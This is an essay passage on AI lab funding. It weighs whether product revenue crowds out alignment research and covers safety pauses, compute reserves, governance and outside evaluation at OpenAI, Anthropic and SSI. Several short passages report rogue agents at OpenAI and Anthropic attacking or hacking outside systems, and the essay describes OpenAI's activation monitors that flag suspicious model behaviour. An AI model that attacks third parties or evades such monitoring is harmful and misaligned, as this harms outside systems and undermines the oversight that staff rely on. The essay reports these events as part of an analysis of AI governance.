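The tension between pace and caution grew as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow the release of new capabilities. Soon afterwards the company was considering whether to release a new model before the listing to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three people cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.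 He also noted its claim that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and accused the company of recklessness in continuing to develop advanced AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision and was showing that a company could "build AI carefully and succeed commercially."

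Coxon objected mainly to the pace of capability research, not to a shortage of chips for alignment researchers. A lab could meet every request from its alignment team and still move too fast for him. His resignation is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic is racing than that products have crowded out its alignment work.

### Pauses and delayed releases

The labs have also given up speed for safety. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company's largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that the models were aligned. When OpenAI moved work on Astra to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first, whereas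 Leike's team had been a low priority when it asked for chips.

OpenAI also began to monitor much more of its training and testing. Small detectors read a model's internal activity as the model produces each word or part of a word, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the training or testing if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

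This monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. The 20% OpenAI promised in 2023 was a separate figure, a share of all the compute it had secured. If the monitored work used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 5% to the total. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the cost, so the money has to come from its other resources. Most of it pays for safety work rather than alignment research, though OpenAI also said it was applying its alignment methods at more stages of training.

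The pause was not entirely voluntary. It followed a serious accident and a test on August 7 suggesting that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes experts who thought OpenAI's own policy might already have required a halt. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued throughout. Still, OpenAI delayed models it meant to sell, shortly before an expected stock-market listing, when a delay could be especially costly.

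Anthropic's pause the same summer also followed accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggests that the two companies were competing to look more careful while trying not to lose customers to each other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI safety standards group, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such accidents.

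Anthropic has also delayed models without an accident prompting it to. It put off training a new base model for more than a month to make the model harder to steal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), and its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and revenue growth. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. Better security isn't alignment work, but these delays are evidence against the idea that a lab with paying customers always puts sales first.

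Investors may be more tolerant of delay than critics assume. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose when it paused the release in late November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Investors may have taken the pause as a sign that the model was very powerful, or been relieved that the company was avoiding a scandal. One rise in the share price can't show that they would accept a year's delay.

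Researchers put pressure on the labs as well. The best are so scarce that some have received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor said in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) that chief executives had to prioritize safety to keep them. More than 1,100 employees of four companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed, and some people in the industry credited the letter for the summer's pauses. Product revenue helps pay these researchers, so it may strengthen people who resist product pressure. But their influence has limits. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

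### Who talks, and what becomes news

Most of the evidence for neglect comes from people who quit, or who spoke anonymously because they were unhappy. Leike, Kokotajlo and Coxon left because they disagreed with their employers, so they are probably more critical than the average researcher. Researchers who got all the chips they asked for had little reason to talk to reporters.

But fear also kept critics quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that could strip them of their shares if they criticized the company or even mentioned the agreement. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was fixing its paperwork. For a researcher with shares worth millions, the threat alone could be enough to deter criticism. Public complaints from before then may therefore understate how many people were unhappy, even if they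 overstate how unhappy the typical researcher was.

Complaints from people who stay avoid part of this problem. Curi reported that several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. They had more to lose than he did. Anthropic's policy says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, which may be one reason outsiders hear so much about its disagreements. Labs with fewer public disputes may have employees who are more afraid to speak up.

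The companies decide most of what outsiders can check. OpenAI has not published figures to support Chen's statement about long-term research. On August 19, 2026, Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks. Both labs had good reasons to publicize their pauses when they did, because regulators were watching and share sales were coming up. Outsiders would probably never learn of a pause that a lab considered and rejected.

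News coverage also favors losses. If an alignment team of 30 people loses 14 in a year and hires 20, reporters will write about the 14, particularly if some of them are famous, even though the team grew to 36. The larger team could still be weaker if only the people who left knew how to lead the work. DeepMind's alignment team grew quickly in 2023 and 2024, but far fewer people heard about that than about the end of Superalignment.

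## Whether other sources of money would serve alignment better

OpenAI turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips while it was selling ChatGPT. Those refusals count against product funding only if the team would have fared better under another feasible source of money, which is the argument's sixth premise. AI labs have relied on donations, investors who did not ask for a product, and a parent company's profits. Governments and charities have also paid for alignment research outside the labs.

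### OpenAI's donors

OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments when it began in 2015, but OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, about a seventh of the pledge. Amazon also gave it $1.8 million in cloud credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google each gave at least $50 million. These bring the total to roughly a quarter of the pledge.

The announced figure was chosen partly to impress. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Elon Musk urged a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to an email that OpenAI (2024) quoted in a post answering his lawsuit. Musk offered in the same email to cover whatever other donors did not, but he gave less than $45 million.

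In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders tried to calculate how much compute AGI might take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. By 2019 they thought they would have to raise about $10 billion in all. That was almost 200 times the nonprofit's 2018 expenses, which were $51 million according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI has an interest in stressing how little donors could give, because Musk accused it of betraying a charity by taking investors' money. He asked a court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo the company's for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). The trial did not settle that accusation, because the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*).

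Donors can also put pressure on a lab, and a lab without customers can still depend on a single donor. According to OpenAI, Musk asked in late 2017 for majority ownership of a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive. He withheld his funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries.

The donor-funded years produced a good deal of alignment work relative to the money spent. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published their first experiments with human feedback in 2017, and OpenAI researchers proposed AI debate in 2018. Neither project needed much compute. But researchers could not test feedback training on a large language model until someone had paid for one. OpenAI trained GPT-3 after taking Microsoft's investment and before selling anything, so investors made that possible, not donors or customers.

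### DeepMind and its parent

OpenAI's founders also considered finding a wealthy parent company. In early 2018 Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called it the only path that could hope to compete with Google, though Tesla lost nearly $1 billion that year.

Google gave DeepMind far more money than donors gave OpenAI. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £470 million (about $600 million) in 2018, which Google covered. That is more than four times all the cash OpenAI raised as a donor-funded lab. The next year's accounts show that DeepMind's parent had waived another £1.1 billion of debt. Google's advertisers had no more say in DeepMind's research than AT&T's telephone customers had in Bell Labs' work.

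Commercial demands still reached DeepMind, though slowly by the standards of AI research. It reported its first profit in 2020, because other companies in Google's group had paid it £826 million for its services. Its remaining protection from commercial demands ended with the 2023 merger, nine years into the arrangement.

DeepMind's alignment researchers used those years to help invent training from human feedback and to build small test worlds in which an agent could earn its reward by misbehaving. The team kept growing quickly after the merger, despite the loss of protection. It is harder for an outsider to tell whether the team's choice of questions changed.

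Few labs could copy this arrangement, because a parent company needs enormous profits from another business and a reason to spend them on AI. It also usually wants control of the result.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The new company says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and that its business model keeps safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Hetzner (2024) pointed out that the founders had not explained how the company would cover its costs or earn investors a return.

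Investors still funded SSI, which raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Meta reportedly tried to buy the company that summer. SSI refused, and one of its founders left for Meta. In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, invested an undisclosed sum that FutureSearch puts at $5 billion. SSI said the deal would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

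The company has therefore raised about $8 billion with no revenue. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) reported that by mid-November 2026 the company had released no model, product, paper or demonstration in 29 months, and gave it a 5% chance of releasing anything by the end of the year. Its fundraising is the best evidence for the sixth premise, because it shows that a lab that sells nothing can raise money on this scale, at least if its founder is as famous as Sutskever.

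SSI's insulation from the market may not last. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first. "Maybe," he said. He liked staying out of the market's "rat race", which he said forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought the work might take a long time, and he saw value in the public seeing powerful AI. Over the previous year he had come to care more about releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people can't easily imagine systems that don't exist yet. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would "reveal itself".

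Sutskever's change of mind helps the defenders of product funding, since he had built his company on the opposite plan. He said he changed his mind because people need to see what is coming, and he did not attribute it to investor pressure. A lab could meet that need with free demonstrations, but a gradual release is also the easiest way to start earning revenue.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) said some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One investor said a launch was days away, but no launch followed. Globes also expected SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying Nvidia's processors. An investor that sells chips to the lab can get some of its money back without waiting for a product, but it does best if the lab keeps buying more chips.

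Having no customers also did not lead SSI to put alignment before capabilities. It says it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Nvidia (2026), which said it had been given rare access to SSI's research, described the work as a new direction toward "robustly aligned" AI. Alignment researchers elsewhere have had no such access. If SSI found a good method in 2025, its rivals have been training models without it since then. OpenAI and Anthropic publish alignment results that others can use, despite their commercial pressures.

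### Governments and charities

Public and charitable funding for alignment research is much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute started a grant program called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 it had £27 million, including contributions from AI companies. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety, offered about $40 million in a call for proposals in early 2025. These figures are for single programs, not the whole field, but they indicate the scale of funding.

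The table shows how long each sum would last at Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, using the estimates of $6.5 billion for research compute and $390 million for safety.

| Source of money | Amount | Would cover Anthropic's research compute for | Would cover its safety compute for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, by February 2026 | £27 million | 1 day | 17 days |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $40 million | 1 day | 19 days |
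| OpenAI's cash donations | $137 million | 4 days | 9 weeks |
| DeepMind's loss in 2018 | About $600 million | 17 days | 9 months |
| SSI's investors | About $8 billion | 7 months | 10 years |

No donor in the table could fund a frontier lab for a week. But grants support more alignment work than that comparison suggests, because they pay mostly for people, and theoretical work needs little compute.

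The last row is a bigger problem for defenders of product funding. If SSI spent its $8 billion evenly over four years, it could match Anthropic's safety compute with 39% of its budget, a plausible share for a company focused on safety. Sutskever made a related argument to Patel, saying that rivals use their compute largely to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. Patel answered that OpenAI was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had then raised in total.

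The largest new source of charitable money comes from the AI business itself. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) puts the OpenAI shares held by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, at about $130 billion in October 2025. Just 0.3% of that would cover everything OpenAI's donors and cloud sponsors are known to have given before 2019, with enough left over for several Alignment Projects. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of this value is on paper, not cash available for grants. It also quotes a critic who asks whether the foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". If OpenAI's sales disappoint, the foundation will have less to give, so alignment researchers funded by its grants would still depend on products.

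### Pressure that comes later

Defenders of product funding can point out that OpenAI's investors were patient for only about a year. In 2019 the company put off the question of returns. It now says that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital: "So we built our first product."

OpenAI had legal protection against this kind of pressure. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, argues that nonprofit control gave the company an enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. That duty did not stop OpenAI from building a product, and was never meant to, since the directors could reasonably believe that selling access served the mission. On this evidence, money from investors delays such pressure, and how long depends on how soon the lab needs more money.

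A delay can still be useful. A lab with four years before its first customers might use them to settle its training methods and hire its alignment team. It might also spend them on capabilities, and then release its first product without having learned how people misuse a model. Patel made this point with airplanes and the Linux operating system, which became safer mainly because people used them and engineers fixed what went wrong.

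Defenders add that a lab without revenue has little influence over how AI develops. Other developers can ignore its safety methods, and governments have little reason to consult it. It may also fall behind. FutureSearch does not expect SSI to have a frontier model until about 2031. If rivals build dangerous systems in 2028, SSI's alignment work will help only if it applies to their systems and SSI shares it in time.

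### A smaller and slower lab

Critics of product funding reply that a lab has to do a lot of capabilities research to have influence at the frontier. At Anthropic, each extra dollar for safety may come with almost $16 for other research, most of it presumably on capabilities. A smaller lab would do less alignment work, but it would also advance capabilities less, which would leave everyone more time for alignment.

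The lab that grew tenfold did 40 units of alignment work a year with product funding and 30 with donations. Suppose that, if the lab ran on donations, someone would build a dangerous system in eight years. The lab would do 240 units of alignment work by then. With product funding it would do that much in six years, so it would do more alignment work before the dangerous system is built unless its revenue brings that system forward by more than two years.

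But other people are working on alignment too. If the rest of the field does 60 units a year, the total with a donor-funded lab is 90 units a year, or 720 over eight years. With a product-funded lab, the total is 100 a year and reaches 720 in 7.2 years, so the lab does net harm if its revenue makes the system arrive more than about ten months sooner. The lab's own accounts would not include this loss, because it falls on researchers who work elsewhere.

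The case for product funding is strong if other labs would have advanced at the same speed anyway. Google had the money and the researchers, and Musk thought in 2018 that even Tesla's backing would give OpenAI only a small chance of competing with it. Christiano's and his critic's guesses about ChatGPT also suggest that other labs would have kept pace, since even the highest guess, 16 weeks, is well under ten months.

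However, those guesses were about one release, not years of revenue. OpenAI itself claims a larger influence. It says that competition in AI is "vibrant" partly because of OpenAI's progress, and it cites the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies now invest. Having claimed that influence, OpenAI can't easily argue that the industry would have moved just as fast without it.

The argument is also stronger for one lab than for all of them together. Each of five labs might truthfully say that its sales bring the dangerous system forward by only five months, but together they would bring it forward by about two years. A founder deciding whether to start selling can reasonably treat rivals' speed as fixed, but a government deciding what to allow has to consider the labs' combined effect.

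### Working inside the labs or outside

The value of product funding also depends on where alignment researchers do the most good. If they need to be inside a leading lab, funding that keeps them out of one is a poor substitute for product revenue, even if the funders are willing to wait longer for results.

People who favor working inside AI companies point out that an employee can study a model months before its release and can object while the company is still deciding what to do with it. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter with the summer's pauses, although outsiders had been asking for pauses for years.

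The first argument for doing alignment research outside AI labs is independence, since lab employees own shares that lose value if their findings hurt sales. Working inside a lab also doesn't guarantee resources. Superalignment's researchers were inside OpenAI and still couldn't get chips. Employees may also improve the product they are worried about, as feedback training did, and their presence can reassure recruits and regulators that a lab is responsibly run. Research on harm from products already in use also seems to depend on outsiders, judging by the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted.

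Much of the disagreement is about who would take a lab's alignment job if a given researcher turned it down. Suppose she would do 10 units of alignment work a year inside the lab, or 5 outside it with weaker models. If she turns the job down and the lab hires someone who does 8 units and would not otherwise have worked on alignment, the field gets 13 units, compared with 10 if she had joined. If the lab leaves the post empty, the field gets only 5. She should join if people like her are rare, as those who can lead a team probably are. A competent researcher early in her career is easier to replace and may do more good on a grant.

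This calculation could change if labs let outside researchers study unreleased models. She might then do 9 units a year on a grant instead of 5, and she would have less reason to join a lab even if nobody else took the job. Anthropic already plans to give outside evaluators more access. Extending that access to alignment researchers would make charitable money much more effective, but it would also make them dependent on companies that fund their models through products and can withdraw access when they dislike a finding.

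## Reserving compute and authority for alignment

A lab could keep selling products and still protect alignment by reserving a share of its compute that product teams can't use. This would limit the substitution effect, because alignment's share could not fall below that level however rewarding products became. The amount of alignment work would also grow with the lab. OpenAI's 20% pledge failed partly because nobody had settled what it was 20% of or who could enforce it, so any new proposal has to specify both.

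### How much to reserve

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. If Anthropic had given safety a third of its research compute instead of about 6% in the first half of 2026, the cost of safety's share would have risen from about $390 million to about $2.2 billion. The extra $1.8 billion is less than half of the company's cash flow for those six months, which Mowshowitz puts at $3.9 billion. Anthropic could probably have afforded the increase, though it might not have found enough spare chips.

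In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the government set minimum shares of compute for labs to spend on customers and safety. A lab might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on customers and at least 25% on safety work that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. Regulators would measure how capable the models were and adjust the minimums. The other three options in the paper include a temporary pause and a ceiling on risk that outside assessors would enforce.

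LessWrong user ptd (2026) makes a smaller demand in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and ptd cites an estimate that AI able to outperform top human experts would score about 210, so the 25% share would begin only shortly before that point. ptd bases the 25% figure on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. ptd admits the demand looks feeble beside the AI Futures Project's, but thinks labs might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

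The table applies each proposal to a lab that has 100 units of compute and gives 45 to customers, unless the proposal requires more. It treats the call for a third of budgets as a call for a third of research compute.

| | Customers | Safety | Capability research | Safety per unit of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Bengio and colleagues | 45 | 18 | 37 | 0.5 |
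| ptd | 45 | 25 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 70 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Dean and Larsen would cap capability research instead. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example of a looser cap, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. A cap can therefore greatly improve the ratio of safety to capability research while giving alignment researchers only modestly more compute.

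These last two plans give customers more compute than they have now. A lab that followed them would sell more and do much less capability research. If the plans are right, a lab can keep its products and still protect alignment work, but it has to stop spending most of the proceeds on building stronger models.

Reserving a share of compute also doesn't determine what researchers use it for. A lab could meet a 25% minimum with pre-release tests and fixes for its chatbot, without ever studying how to supervise systems more capable than today's. A minimum for alignment research alone would prevent some of this, though someone would still have to decide what counted as alignment research.

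The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six AI and chip companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, does not set a share of compute for alignment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. A company could satisfy all four layers while cutting its alignment research in half. The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

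### Who should give up the compute

Gan's model is mainly designed to work out whether a lab should take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. The lab in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With that split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The lab's stock of compute doubles every six months.

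Danger accumulates with every month the lab spends at a given level of capability and with each step to a higher level. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the normal learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance through studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute, so tripling that share from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by only about 37%.

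If the lab takes the compute from customers, each new capability still arrives on its original date, but customers get less service until the lab finishes. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level but also keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning time outweighs the longer exposure to danger, and compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than the same amount taken from customers.

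Slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the system is finished. If customers can use all those chips immediately, their share of compute will jump from 45% to 95%, so each month of delay is a large loss to them. The loss is much smaller if they can't use any of the chips, perhaps because the hardware suits training better than serving, and their share stays at 45%.

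Gan compares the two sources when safety has 14.8% of the compute and customers have 35.2%. The table shows the effect of giving safety one more percentage point. The units are Gan's own, so the values are meaningful only when compared between rows.

| Source of the extra point | Danger removed | Services customers lose | Danger removed per unit of lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
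| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research in the first case for capability research, but more in the second. The better source depends on whether customers' share after completion is above or below 63.5%. Above that threshold, customers gain so much from the finished system that they are better off losing some service now than waiting longer for completion. Below it, the compute should come from capability research.

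This threshold applies when capability research starts with half of the compute. By Gan's square-root rule, taking away one percentage point of the compute slows capability research by about 1% if it starts with 50%, but by only about 0.7% if it starts with 73%. The threshold therefore rises as capability research's share grows. Once that share passes 64%, the threshold is above 95%, which is more than customers could ever receive. Capability research should then give up the compute, however many of the freed chips customers can use.

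According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research there should give up the compute for alignment. But that 73% also includes safety work, free users and the company's own use of Claude. If these made up more than nine percentage points, capability research had less than 64%, and the answer would again depend on what customers could do with the freed chips. The answer also depends on how customers value service. Gan assumes that four times as much service is worth twice as much to them. If it were worth nearly three times as much, the compute should come from customers even if they could use none of the freed chips.

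### Spending early

Gan finds that safety compute should be largest at the start, relative to the compute that serves customers. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, so it is more useful than knowledge gained in the last month, which reduces almost none. Early safety work also takes less service away from customers, because the lab starts with fewer chips and weaker models, so each percentage point of its compute does less for them.

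In the model, good timing has a large benefit. If customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, giving safety a constant 14.8% of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the lab instead starts at 26% and drops to 5% about three tenths of the way to the finished system, the probability falls to 52%. A more finely adjusted plan that starts with over a third of compute in safety lowers it to 51%. Customers lose the same amount of service under all three plans.

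If the starting probability is 25%, the finely adjusted plan lowers it to 14%. None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would lower the risk to 40%. Gan therefore assumed that safety research works. In a version where safety research is a quarter as productive, the probability of catastrophe is 98% with no extra safety compute and 97% with a constant share of 14.5%. The fall from 75% to 51% also comes from a plan that Gan does not recommend for Anthropic, in which customers give up all the compute.

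Early spending conflicts with ptd's proposal, which would raise the safety share as models became more capable. Defenders of product funding might side with ptd, since they argue that alignment researchers need strong models to study. According to Gan's rough test of that argument, shifting safety compute later, relative to customers' compute, can make sense only if the productivity of safety research rises more than threefold between the start and the finished system. Nobody has measured whether productivity rises that much.

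The model also has only one lab, which has no interests of its own and follows the regulator's instructions. Real labs have rivals and reasons to keep using their chips for capability research.

### Relabeling and work with two purposes

A lab with 6 units of safety work and 94 of capability research could reach a 25% safety minimum by relabeling 19 units of capability research as safety work. It could start with borderline work, such as repairing faulty training environments or training models to follow instructions. Dean and Larsen count misclassification among the attacks that worry them most, and point out that staff with a target to meet can misclassify work without deliberate deception.

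Lifland and colleagues try to avoid disputes over what counts as safety work by requiring labs to publish all the code and results from their reserved compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors would only need to check that labs had done so. A lab that hid capability research in the reserve would be giving it to its competitors. Labs would also have a reason to keep commercially valuable alignment work, such as their recipes for training a helpful chatbot, out of the reserve. The reserve would then go mainly to work that no customer pays for, which is the work that critics of product funding most want to protect.

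A rule requiring labs to publish their safety research would need exceptions, because some of that research explains how to make a model deceive its developers or get around its safeguards. A lab could abuse those exceptions. The rule also can't stop a lab from wasting the reserved compute, since a company that resented the requirement could run large, uninformative experiments and publish the results.

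Dean and Larsen would have companies report how they used their compute, perhaps every two weeks. Companies would also describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of that compute were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If a fiftieth were mislabeled, the chance would be 45%. An auditor would still have to recognize from the description that the project was mislabeled. Dean and Larsen also want the reports to appear eventually in financial disclosures, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

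Even when safety work is labeled honestly, some of it can also make models more capable. Gan tests 13 assumptions about how safety research works and asks how much worse a regulator would do by choosing a constant rule before knowing which is true. When safety work has no effect on capabilities, choosing early does almost no harm. When each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does, the risk of catastrophe can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. In those cases the lab finishes sooner, so customers lose less service than expected, and an informed regulator would have required more safety work. In this exercise, finding out whether safety work advances capabilities is more valuable than finding out whether safety research is weak.

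No lab publishes audited accounts of any of this. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research, short of switching off the chips, needs such accounts, because a lab can evade the limit by using unmonitored compute. A minimum for alignment compute would need them too. The accord already asks companies to hire outside auditors, but it gives the auditors no compute figures to check.

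### Anthropic's benefit purpose, trust and founders

An accurate account can show that a lab has broken its promise, but someone also needs the power to make the lab keep it when product teams want the chips. Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving a say to people other than ordinary shareholders.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can defend alignment spending that will never earn money. They must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But these duties don't specify how much to spend, and the company's stated purpose includes developing advanced AI, so the directors can defend capability research in the same way. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests, so a member of the public harmed by a misaligned model could not sue on that ground.

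The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. According to Anthropic's registration statement, it can elect and remove a majority of the board. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the choice of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' share pays anything. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company and to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

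These arrangements could protect alignment work from impatient investors, such as the activist who campaigned at DuPont before it gave up its separate central laboratory. At Anthropic, the founders could outvote all outside shareholders combined. If the founders reserved a third of the company's research compute for alignment, or held back a profitable model for a year, investors could sell their shares but couldn't replace the founders. Bernstein's study of stock market listings gives some reason to think this protection matters.

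The argument against relying on founders' special shares is that they protect the founders' discretion rather than alignment work. Anthropic's founders were running the company when safety used about 6% of its research compute, and their special share makes it easier for them to either keep that figure or raise it. The share also doesn't relieve the pressure from customers, rivals or the company's commitments to pay for compute.

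Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would stop them. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it seems well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety. He expects it to gain real control only after enough founders leave. The staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI suggests that a board's formal authority can be weak even when employees have no formal power to overrule it. Employees who hold valuable shares may not support trustees who want to slow the company down.

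Anthropic's trust also has no compute of its own. Its trustees can replace directors but can't assign chips, so they are in a weaker position than the research chief in the earlier example. The Superalignment team could not use its reserved share of compute without asking permission, and a head of alignment who could would have power closer to that chief's.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can't allocate compute either, but they can find out how a company used it. In 2026 Anthropic gave staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took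 no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was too small and its questions too crude. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outside opinion would be especially useful if a lab had promised to reserve more compute after crossing such a threshold, because the lab would have a reason to overlook the crossing.

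The evaluators also depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's reports, though METR could disclose the removals. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. People worried about a race should take that reason seriously, but the removals mean readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

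Secrecy is a weaker excuse for not disclosing alignment's share of compute. A rival would learn little about how to build a better model from knowing that alignment took 9% of Anthropic's research compute in a quarter. METR examined data on compute and headcount to estimate how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, and those data are much of what would be needed to measure alignment's share.

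If evaluators reported that a lab had missed a promised share, someone else would have to act. At Anthropic, the trustees could replace directors, and the founders could change the budget the same day. Customers might not care. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord states that its measures might eventually become law. A legal minimum would also bind rivals, so no lab would lose ground by obeying it. Until there is a legal minimum, a lab's leaders can cancel a reserve whenever they decide the race has become too close.
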